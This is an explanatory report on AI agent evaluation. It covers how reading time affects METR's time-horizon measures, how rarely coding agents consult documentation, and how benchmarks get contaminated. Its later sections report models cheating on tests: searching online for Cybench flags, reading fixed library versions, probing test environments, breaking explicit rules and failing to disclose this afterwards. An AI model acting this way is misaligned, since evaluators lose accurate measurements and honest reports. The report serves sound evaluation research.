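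Suppose reading takes up a quarter of the human time on every task and METR subtracts it, so that each $t$ becomes $0.75\,t$. Since only the ratio $h/t$ matters, the horizon $h$ becomes $0.75\,h$ and $\beta$ does not change. A two-hour horizon falls to 90 minutes, and the 80% horizon also falls by a quarter.

Similarly, if people spent two of the eight hours on RE-Bench reading, they would have six hours left to reach the same pass mark.

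The doubling time comes from a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date and $D$ is the doubling time. Cutting every horizon by 25% subtracts 0.415 from $a$, because $\log_2 0.75 \approx -0.415$. This moves the line down but doesn't change its slope, because $D$ stays the same.

This makes little difference to forecasts. In a projection that Kwa and colleagues worked through, which starts from o1's 39-minute horizon and doubles it every 218 days, AI systems reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, a 25% cut to every horizon delays it by about three months. The projection is old, but the same reasoning applies to any steady exponential trend.

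A cut of this size is also similar to the effect of other choices METR had to make about human times. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, an ordinary average of several people's times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

Individual times vary by much more than reading adds to them. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some of that variation is random and averages out over many tasks, but reading time doesn't, because it makes every human time longer.

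### When the share of reading depends on task length

The recordings suggest that instructions take a larger share of short tasks than of long ones, although assuming a uniform 25% makes the algebra easier. If every task contained five minutes of instructions and METR subtracted them, a ten-minute task would shrink by half and an eight-hour task by about 1%.

Suppose models' horizons grew from ten minutes to eight hours, a factor of 48. If removing reading time shortened each horizon by five minutes, the growth would be from 5 minutes to 7 hours and 55 minutes, a factor of 95. That is about 6.6 doublings in the same period instead of 5.6, so the doubling time would be 15% shorter. If reading instead took up a quarter of an eight-hour task and none of a ten-minute one, removing it would reduce the growth to a factor of 36 and make the doubling time 8% longer.

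The horizons would not fall by exactly five minutes, because METR would have to refit the curve. Tasks of 6 and 12 minutes would become tasks of 1 and 7 minutes, which are much further apart on a logarithmic scale. This would change the best-fitting value of $\beta$, and therefore the whole curve.

Small changes in results on short tasks can have surprisingly large effects on long time horizons. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the model's curve could be much steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. The recordings show people spending the most time on instructions in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, so METR's choice about that time could affect horizons measured in hours.

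METR also tried counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The aim was to limit the effect of overestimated task lengths, not to account for reading time. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and older models' by less, which makes the trend slightly flatter.

The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of problems from SWE-bench, exclude much of the time spent reading. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues had their own baseliners attempt a few of the problems without this preparation. Four fixes that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, compared with the 4 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to that category. On two problems estimated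 at one to four hours, the baseliners averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

The missing orientation time therefore mattered most on easy problems, which are the ones weaker models can solve. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. Progress across the same models appeared much faster on SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, than on METR's tasks, where it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024.

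Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' low estimates for easy problems might explain the difference, but they had only seven human attempts, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Still, an effect of this size is plausible, because an eightfold error at one end of the scale equals three doublings, and Claude 3 Opus and o1 were only 2.6 doublings apart on METR's tasks.

The same error would matter less over a longer range of task lengths. In its note on limitations, METR argues that even an error correlated with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If human times at one end were wrong by a factor of two relative to the other, the doubling time would change by about 7% or 8%.

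This is reassuring about the trend since 2019 but less so about any recent acceleration. The note reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much the trend sped up in 2025. Reading time could cause such errors, because a researcher who estimates that a task takes twelve hours may or may not have included the hours a newcomer would need to understand it.

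Removing the time spent on instructions would probably shorten METR's measured doubling time slightly, because instructions take up so much of the short tasks in the recordings. The effect of removing all reading is harder to predict, because the only evidence for the longest tasks is an impression that people spend the first two of eight hours on research.

### Whether reading belongs in the measured time

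Reading time arguably should count when the person who would otherwise do the work is also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An agent also starts with no history on the project, so such a person is a natural comparison. A company that hired a contractor to fix the missing-file error would pay for all 81 minutes, and an agent that fixes it saves the company that amount. The results from METR's repository also support counting reading time, since the contractors' times predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' times did.

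METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they need to look up fewer things. If researchers subtracted lookup time from the human times, the comparison would leave out a real advantage of the agents. If reading is what allows people to improve later, as Parikh believes, it is as much a part of the work as typing.

The argument against counting reading time is that many companies already employ the maintainer. For them, an agent saves 5 minutes on that error, so a horizon based on contractors' times greatly overstates the labour the agent replaces. METR says that its human times "likely overestimate" how long an expert takes, because professionals know much more about their own projects than a baseliner can. But Kwa and colleagues note that their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer,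 which would make the measured times shorter.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that the tasks in METR's study tend to need no additional context, which makes them very different from most real work. If so, counting reading time still doesn't make the human times realistic. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute much. A baseliner who spends four minutes on instructions and ten on half-remembered commands has done very little of that kind of learning.

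The two positions are easier to reconcile when the reading is divided by purpose. Working out how to submit an answer to METR's software is a by-product of the test, with no equivalent in the ordinary work of either the contractor or the maintainer. Looking up how to do port forwarding is part of both jobs, since maintainers forget commands too. The dispute is over time spent learning the codebase, and whether to count it depends on whether the agent would replace someone who already knows the code. Unlike METR, *TasteVal* paid its experts to read up on the field before their time began, although they still had to learn about the specific problem during the task.

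METR's suite gives each task a single length that covers both reading and work. Researchers could not separate the two for most of the long tasks, because those lengths are estimates with no human baseline.

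## How often agents look things up, and what they gain

Records of coding sessions show that reading documentation is a small share of what agents do, and web searches seem to be rarer still. This supports part of the common claim that people read before they start, while agents begin work at once and rarely research. In experiments that gave models the relevant documentation, gains ranged from nothing to tens of percentage points, depending largely on whether the model already had the information.

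### What coding sessions record

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It covers 557 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real work sessions that developers chose to share. A program split each transcript into events, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, and identified documentation by file names and locations. Of the 94,813 events, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documentation, and 316 sessions (56.7%) included at least one such event.

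The 3.2% overstates how much agents read, because it includes writing documentation. Agents read or searched documentation 1,615 times and created or edited it 1,401 times. Reading and searching made up 1.7% of events, or about three in an average session of 170.

Little of this documentation was the reference material that a person would look up. Instruction files written for agents, such as AGENTS.md, accounted for 35.4% of the documentation events, and the agents' own working notes for another 25.1%. API references, which describe a software library's functions, accounted for only 1.3%, and agents consulted them about once every 15 sessions.

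Agents also seldom turned to documentation when something went wrong. Gao and Chen found 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or a tool error, and recorded what the agent did next. It read code in 31.0% of cases, repeated the same action in 19.9% and edited something straight away in 15.3%. It read documentation in 5.4% and asked the user in 0.4%. Only 11 of the 109 cases where the agent read documentation had a visible outcome, too few to tell whether this worked better than the alternatives.

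The method covers only files in the project, so it misses websites, docstrings (descriptions written inside the code itself) and what the model learned in training. An agent that searched the web twenty times for an error message could have no documentation events. The method also misses instruction files that the scaffold loads automatically at the start. A language model sorted the ambiguous files, and nobody has checked its labels. About 87% of the SWE-chat collection comes from one family of agents. The sessions also involve real users, who prompted 20.4% of the documentation events, while benchmark agents usually work without a user.

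The 1.7% is a share of events, so it can't be compared directly with the quarter or more of their time that METR's baseliners spent reminding themselves of relevant information. Reading a long manual counts as one event, just like a one-line edit. Gao and Chen had no human sessions to compare, but they cite earlier research in which developers also relied more on code and colleagues than on documentation, so people might have a low count by the same method.

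In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 438 programming tasks with internet access. Web access made up less than 1% of the agents' tool calls. The agents averaged between 12 and 57 steps per task, so they made fewer than one web call per task on average. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so low web use is not limited to 2024 agents. But the tasks were bug fixes and new features in Python projects, where the agents could find most of what they needed in the code.

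### Days of work and an open web

Research gives an agent more reason to read widely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original authors graded the result. Because the original papers were not yet public, the agent could look up related work but not the papers' findings.

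The authors rejected both papers. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but their papers "engaged only shallowly with the literature". The reviewers also thought the work was not well justified relative to earlier and comparable research. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

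This evidence comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. A shallow discussion of the literature also doesn't show how much an agent read, because the agent could have opened dozens of papers and used them badly.

*Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, reports that 34 of 45 submissions from agents with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed the requirements on literature and originality, compared with 29 of 90 from agents with proprietary models. All the agents could search the web, so access alone doesn't explain the gap. The weaker agents may have searched less or made poorer use of what they found. The main results include each agent's hours and steps but not its number of searches, which other researchers could count from the public trajectories.

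In 2025, METR remarked that agents using models from 2024 and early 2025 struggled when they had to seek out information. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study completed all the engineering without human help, which must have required learning a good deal about unfamiliar code and tools. They seem to have had a narrower weakness in judging what existing research meant for their own.

### Two explanations for a missing lookup

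When an agent writes a line of code without checking the documentation, it may already be able to use the function correctly, or it may fail to recognize that it needs to look the function up. The transcript can look identical in both cases, but a lookup would waste a little time in the first and prevent an error in the second.

A simple model shows why the lookup rate can't separate the two. Let $k$ be the share of needed facts that the model knows, and $n$ the chance that it notices when it lacks one. Suppose that it looks up every gap it notices, always finds the answer, and never checks what it knows. Then, as shares of all the facts it needs,

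$$\text{lookups} = (1-k)\,n \qquad\qquad \text{errors} = (1-k)(1-n)$$

A model that knows 98% of the facts and notices every gap looks up the other 2% and makes no errors. A model that knows 80% and notices one gap in ten also looks up 2%, but it gets the remaining 18% wrong.

For popular libraries, $k$ is high. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), models answering questions about well-known Python libraries scored between 0.56 and 0.68 with no access to the library's files. Letting them read the code added 0.231 on average, and giving them the documentation as well added another 0.071. The researchers wrote the questions so that full answers required information found only in the documentation, so the gain from documentation would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. An agent that reads the code but skips the documentation, as agents often did in Gao and Chen's sessions, gets most of the benefit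 on libraries like these.

*DoGBench* (2026) tested how well agents without internet access could update the documentation that software projects write for their users. The researchers reviewed 683 runs on the items that no agent solved and found blocked network requests in 73 of them. Most were attempts to install software or check formatting. Agents in only 10 runs (1.5%) tried to fetch outside evidence that was needed for a correct answer but missing from the supplied files.

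The researchers conclude that internet access might have helped on a small number of items. This assumes that agents noticed what they were missing. More runs may have needed missing evidence than the 10 in which agents tried to get it, because an agent that didn't notice the gap would have made no request.

### Libraries that changed after training

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a library adds a function after that date, the model cannot have learned it, so $k$ is zero and the lookup rate equals $n$, the chance that the model notices it doesn't know the function. A model that skips lookups because it knows the answers should start looking things up when it meets such functions. If it looks things up no more often than before and gets the code wrong, it isn't noticing what it doesn't know.

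Several research groups have built tests on changed libraries, but they mostly give the model the documentation instead of letting it choose whether to look it up. These tests measure how much the information helps, but not $n$.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. For example, SciPy removed its function for making histograms and told users to call NumPy's version instead. The models had to write code that used each changed function. One version of the prompt contained only a short note about the change, and the other also contained the full documentation.

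With only the note, the models adopted the change in about 75% of their answers, and 42.55% of those ran correctly. Full documentation raised the share that ran correctly to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own answers against the documentation raised that share by about 11 points. The models were older and mostly small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current models would probably do better in every condition.

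Even with a note about the change, the model sometimes wrote the old function from memory. A lookup that returns the right page therefore doesn't always stop a model from using outdated information.

Any fixed cutoff date becomes outdated as later models train on the newer libraries and learn their functions. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate test for each model. A task stays in the test only if the model fails it three times without documentation and a stronger model solves it with documentation. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 new or changed functions.

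The kind of documentation mattered a great deal:

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code of the function | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

These gains are larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the test includes only tasks that the model failed without help. Still, the errors suggest why a model might not notice that it needs to look something up. Without documentation, the model chose the wrong function, invented one or worked around the right one on 83.1% of the tasks. Giving it the function's name cut this to 41.9%. A model that doesn't know a function exists has little reason to search for it, and can often write something plausible instead. However, this model had no search tool and had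 to answer, so its wrong guesses don't prove that it would have guessed if it could have searched.

Liu and colleagues also made the model rely on a retrieval system, a program that selects passages likely to be relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model scored much lower this way than when the researchers gave it the right documentation directly. Part of the drop remained even on tasks where the five retrieved passages included the right function. A successful lookup therefore also requires the model to pick out the useful passage from the others.

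### Remembering the wrong version

Many programmers have to use an older version of a library. A model's training data may cover that version and several others, so the model has to recall which rules apply to which version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 328 Python problems, each tied to a library version released between 2014 and 2023. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with Seaborn 0.13.0, but it set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter which that version had replaced with two others.

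A model in this position remembers a way to call the function, so it has no obvious gap in its knowledge to notice. Misra and colleagues compared models working alone with models that received up to three retrieved documents. They also let a model try again after showing it the error message from a simple test that its first answer had failed. They scored the answers with separate hidden tests.

| Model | Alone | With retrieved documentation | With an error message and a second try |
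|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation helped all five models by 6 to 10 points, and the error message helped them more. The retrieval system found only about half of the relevant documents, so complete documentation might have closed some of the gap. But error messages can be very informative, as in the Seaborn example, where the message included the names of the two parameters that should replace `bw`. An agent that can run its code gets this kind of feedback within seconds, which may be one reason so few agents in Gao and Chen's sessions consulted the documentation after a failure.

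This complicates the two explanations. An agent may lack a fact, fail to notice, and still finish with correct code because a test caught the mistake. It then loses a little time but no points by not looking the fact up. Agents on research benchmarks can run code too, but a program that uses the wrong statistical method can still run without errors.

Misra and colleagues' models are from 2025 or earlier, but version errors have not disappeared. To build a benchmark called VersionExec, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 without documentation on tasks affected by changes between two versions of a library. The paper discarded every task where the model's code worked with both versions, and enough tasks remained to form the benchmark.

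### Instruction files

Agents in Gao and Chen's sessions used instruction files more than any other kind of document. These files typically describe how a project is organised, which tools it uses and how to run its tests. Their effect is easy to test because a researcher can delete them. Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. They ran each agent with no file, with a file generated by a language model, and with the developers' own file.

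| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the generated files lowered scores by about 2 points and the developers' files raised them by 2.4. Neither change is statistically significant, and each score in the table has a standard error of about 4 points. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, generated files lowered the average score by half a point. They also raised the cost of a run by 20% or more, because agents searched more files and ran more tests.

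When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the generated files did improve scores, by 2.7% on average for the three agents they tested. This suggests that the files had contained useful information, but that the agents could already get it elsewhere in the project.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs by two frontier agents on 17 tasks. How agents received the instruction files made no measurable difference to correctness. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so differences as small as those in the table remain possible. The researchers attribute the agents' failures to a lack of skill in writing the solution, since the files never turned a near miss into a pass.

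In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to add a feature that decides whether a user may open a file. If one rule allowed access and another of equal priority denied it, the feature had to deny access. Nothing in the existing code implied this, so the agent could learn it only from a description. The researchers tried documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that describes a project's code for agents. The documentation was accurate about what the existing code did, but the agent did no better with it than with no documentation.

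The experiments suggest that documentation helps when it contains information that the model doesn't know and can't learn by reading or running the code, such as new functions or unwritten requirements. An overview of a Python project often contains no such information, especially for a model trained on a lot of Python.

This complicates comparisons with people, because a human newcomer may need an overview that an agent can do without. The same document can save a person an hour and raise the cost of an agent's run. A low lookup rate on a task where the agent already knows the key fact is weak evidence of how it would behave on a task where it doesn't.

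### How the set-up changes lookup rates

The number of lookups also depends on how the benchmark is designed. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents wrote programs to solve logic problems. The researchers first let the agents use the internet, then worried that they would find the test problems, which were hidden from them but are available online. For the main experiment, the researchers switched off the web search tools and told the agents not to go online, but left the network connected so that agents could install software. A transcript from this experiment with no web searches would reflect these restrictions, so it can't be used to tell whether the model would otherwise have searched.

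Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of the gap may exist because projects that rely on `uv` are more likely to mention it. Tools specific to one project showed a similar pattern, with 2.5 uses per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 when it did not. A sentence telling agents to check the documentation before using an unfamiliar function might similarly increase lookups.

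More lookups do not guarantee better results. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it more than once, although the scaffold had already put the full text in its prompt. These reads would raise the lookup count without giving the model any new information.

An instruction that works for a repair lasting a dozen steps may also have little effect on research that lasts six days. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to explore before committing to an approach, but the agents ignored the rule and rushed through the exploration in a few hours.

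Scores also depend on the search tool. Misra and colleagues built agents that searched with DuckDuckGo, Perplexity or Google's Gemini. DuckDuckGo is an ordinary search engine, while the other two return answers written by a language model. An agent based on GPT-4o solved the most problems with Perplexity (33.5%, compared with 25.4% with Gemini and 23.9% with DuckDuckGo). When it could also run code, it solved the most with Gemini (50.0%, compared with 41.5% with Perplexity and 33.2% with DuckDuckGo).

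GPT-4o without tools had solved 49.1% of the same problems. The agent with search scored 16 to 25 points lower, but the difference may not be due to searching, because the agent also used a different scaffold and prompt. Misra and colleagues did not run that agent without a search tool, which would have isolated the effect of searching.

Commercial coding assistants, which had both internet access and a command line, did not consistently beat the models alone either. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8%, the same as the model alone. With GPT-4.1, two other assistants scored about 55%, against 48.5% for the model alone, but the gain may have come from running code rather than searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7 points when the researchers put documentation into its prompt, so useful information existed, but Claude Code either did not look for it or looked without benefiting.

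Differences between agents in Gao and Chen's data need similar caution. Claude Code touched documentation in 62.6% of its sessions and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 37.2%. But the two agents worked for different users on different tasks, and some agents open files through typed commands instead of a dedicated reading tool. Before Gao and Chen changed their program to find file names in such commands, one family of agents appeared never to use documentation.

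Developers can also train a model to search more. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, describes ToolCoder, whose designers trained models to decide when to use a search tool to find library functions and how to choose among the results. They did this because models often invented functions or picked unsuitable ones, particularly in libraries that were rare in their training data. Two agents with the same general coding ability could therefore look things up at quite different rates because only one was trained to search.

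## Answers found online and other risks of an open connection

An agent with an internet connection can read a manual, but it can also find the answer to its task or interfere with computers outside the test. Evaluators often take agents offline because of these two risks. People could misuse a connection in the same ways, but they usually keep theirs because they depend on it more, often to look up things an agent already knows. An agent's connection is also much easier to cut off than a person's.

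### What counts as contamination

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, defined solution contamination as a model's access to information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task. Access is improper if the information would not be available in the real situation that the task imitates. On SWE-bench, for example, the fix for each bug is now online, but an engineer facing a new bug has no published fix to copy.

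Solution contamination happens during a run, so, as CAISI points out, it can affect a benchmark published after the model's release. Training on a benchmark's answers, by contrast, affects every run of the model, with or without a connection. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, conclude that a benchmark's designers can't certify in advance that later runs will be clean. Whether a run is clean depends on what the agent could reach and what it did.

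CAISI also separates solution contamination from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the agent learned something about the answer or changed how the scorer treated an answer it already had.

Taking an agent offline stops only some contamination and does not stop grader gaming. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer in a configuration file left in the test environment. A project's version history can also contain the fix that the agent is asked to write. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro, another set of code repairs, came from the version history. It also cites METR's 2025 finding that models exploited loopholes in 0.7% of HCAST runs and over 30% of RE-Bench runs. For RE-Bench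 at least, the files and the scorer may need more attention than the network.

### CAISI's search through old transcripts

CAISI used an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating, and people checked every case of successful cheating the tool reported. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. The participant has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. Competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs after a competition.

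GPT-5 used online solutions to solve Cybench challenges in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read a newer version of the code in two successful runs. The connection was open so that agents could install the software they needed, but the package tools used for this could also fetch the latest version of the library, with the bug already fixed. One of o3's methods was to install that version and read its source.

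Hamin and Edelman found successful solution contamination in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Both rates are lower bounds, because the tool could miss cases. They are also averages across models, including some with no cases. Both SWE-bench Verified cases came from o3, where they make up 0.4% of its 498 runs. CAISI notes that unsuccessful attempts at unintended solutions were much more common.

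The Cybench agents may not have broken any rule, since CAISI later found that it had failed to tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. CAISI still counts these cases as cheating because a copied flag doesn't measure hacking skill.

### Search agents and question sets

More detailed measurements exist for benchmarks of short-answer questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, tested three Perplexity search agents on three such benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

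Their program flagged a question if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address indicated a copy of the benchmark.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

Agents are usually said to have found about 3% of the answers on Hugging Face, but that figure is more accurate for Humanity's Last Exam than for SimpleQA. The exam's creators had restricted access to the official copy, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. In some logs, the agent found the listed answer and chose it over the one it had calculated.

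When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15%. CAISI has described this as a 15% drop in performance, without mentioning that it applies only to the flagged questions. Only 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were flagged, so if the figure means percentage points, the effect on the whole benchmark is about 0.5 points. Han and colleagues argue that even small differences matter on this benchmark, because a single point can change the ranking of models.

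Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of that gain. Some of the rest probably came from legitimate research, and some may have come from leaks on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could see only pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages, including copies and discussions of the questions, had helped.

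These rates depend heavily on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Their detector could overcount, because a page's address doesn't prove that the page displayed the answer, and it could undercount, because it ignored every website other than Hugging Face.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether the retrieved text contained both the question and its answer. They mostly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, on medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent retrieved the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied such questions for years. On MedQA, a similar set, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the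 question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but this figure looks too high. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 whose searches returned no benchmark-related pages (20.8%), but those 77 may simply have been harder. The agent came across an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by 2 points at most.

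A correct answer in the search results isn't always a leak, because many facts are in textbooks and encyclopedias. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web search returned the correct answer for 25.3% of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only 13.8% met the paper's test for contamination, which also required the results to repeat much of the question's wording.

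On research and engineering tasks, an answer is usually a whole program, so an agent is less likely to come across it by accident. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that searches the web while it writes simulated environments in code. On two of its benchmarks (50 tasks in total), nothing the system retrieved shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with the correct solution, though this check would miss a rewritten solution. Known breaches of PaperBench's blacklists were also rare, at 1.5% of runs.

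### Whether instructions are enough

Kouremetis and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, telling agents not to look for the answer. They gave 22 models 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, along with web search and a command line. Each model attempted every challenge under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating. Another included an ordinary instruction to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the flag or solution. The third was severe, with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that any of them would mean automatic failure.

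An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked all the transcripts, and people resolved cases where the two disagreed. Searching for a flag or a walkthrough counted as cheating, but reading documentation or researching a general technique did not. "Probing" in the table means looking for the answer in the agent's own test environment. The column for the ordinary instruction covers 21 models because one run failed.

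| | No instruction | Ordinary instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks with a web search for the answer | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Passes without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |

Instructions therefore work quite well against web searches but much less well against probing. Under the severe instruction, eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. In seven runs under that instruction, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

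Without an instruction, 15% of all runs were passes that involved cheating, about fifty times CAISI's rate for the same benchmark. The models were newer and had dedicated search tools, but the two studies also defined cheating differently. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the competition by name, even if the search found nothing useful. CAISI counted only runs in which the online solution led to success.

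The gap of 15 percentage points between all passes and clean passes has been attributed entirely to cheating. This probably overstates how much cheating inflated the scores, because a model may look up an answer it could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without an instruction, 11 of them with some cheating. Under the ordinary instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. The 21 models with results for both conditions passed 42% of challenges when they could search freely and 36% cleanly under the ordinary instruction, a difference of about 6 points.

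Each model attempted each challenge only once in each condition, so results for individual models are noisy. Even without any cheating, a challenge's result changed between conditions 18.9% of the time. The overall fall in cheating is much too large to come from that noise. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an earlier study of coding tasks in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

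An instruction can also forbid too much. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known vulnerability, CAISI used to forbid agents from looking up any additional details of that vulnerability. It decided this was too broad, because a human researcher would often download the software's source code to study it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new rule that allows the source code but not published analyses of the vulnerability. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

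Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions as a control, because a claim that a test was sound shouldn't depend on whether the tested system followed them. That is reasonable for certifying a single result. But if an evaluator has no time to rebuild an existing benchmark, a one-sentence instruction that prevents most searches is still worth adding.

### Rule-breaking by current models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models break rules in its own hacking tests, where each task has a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. A language model reviewed the transcripts. It may have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. AISI published them in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier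 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers and describes the main types:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | Attacks on other systems; web searches for solutions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | The same, with the highest rate of web searches |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | Attacks on other systems; web searches for solutions |
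| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | Getting around the limits of the test environment |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | The same, with many other violations |

The totals combine web searches for answers with other violations, and they count attempts whether or not they worked. Closing the connection would have prevented the searches, but many of the other violations took place inside the test environment. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in them.

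Evaluators need a record of the agent's actions because asking the model afterwards is not enough. The models' answers did not reliably disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The record can also be unreliable if the agent can change it.

### Harm outside the test

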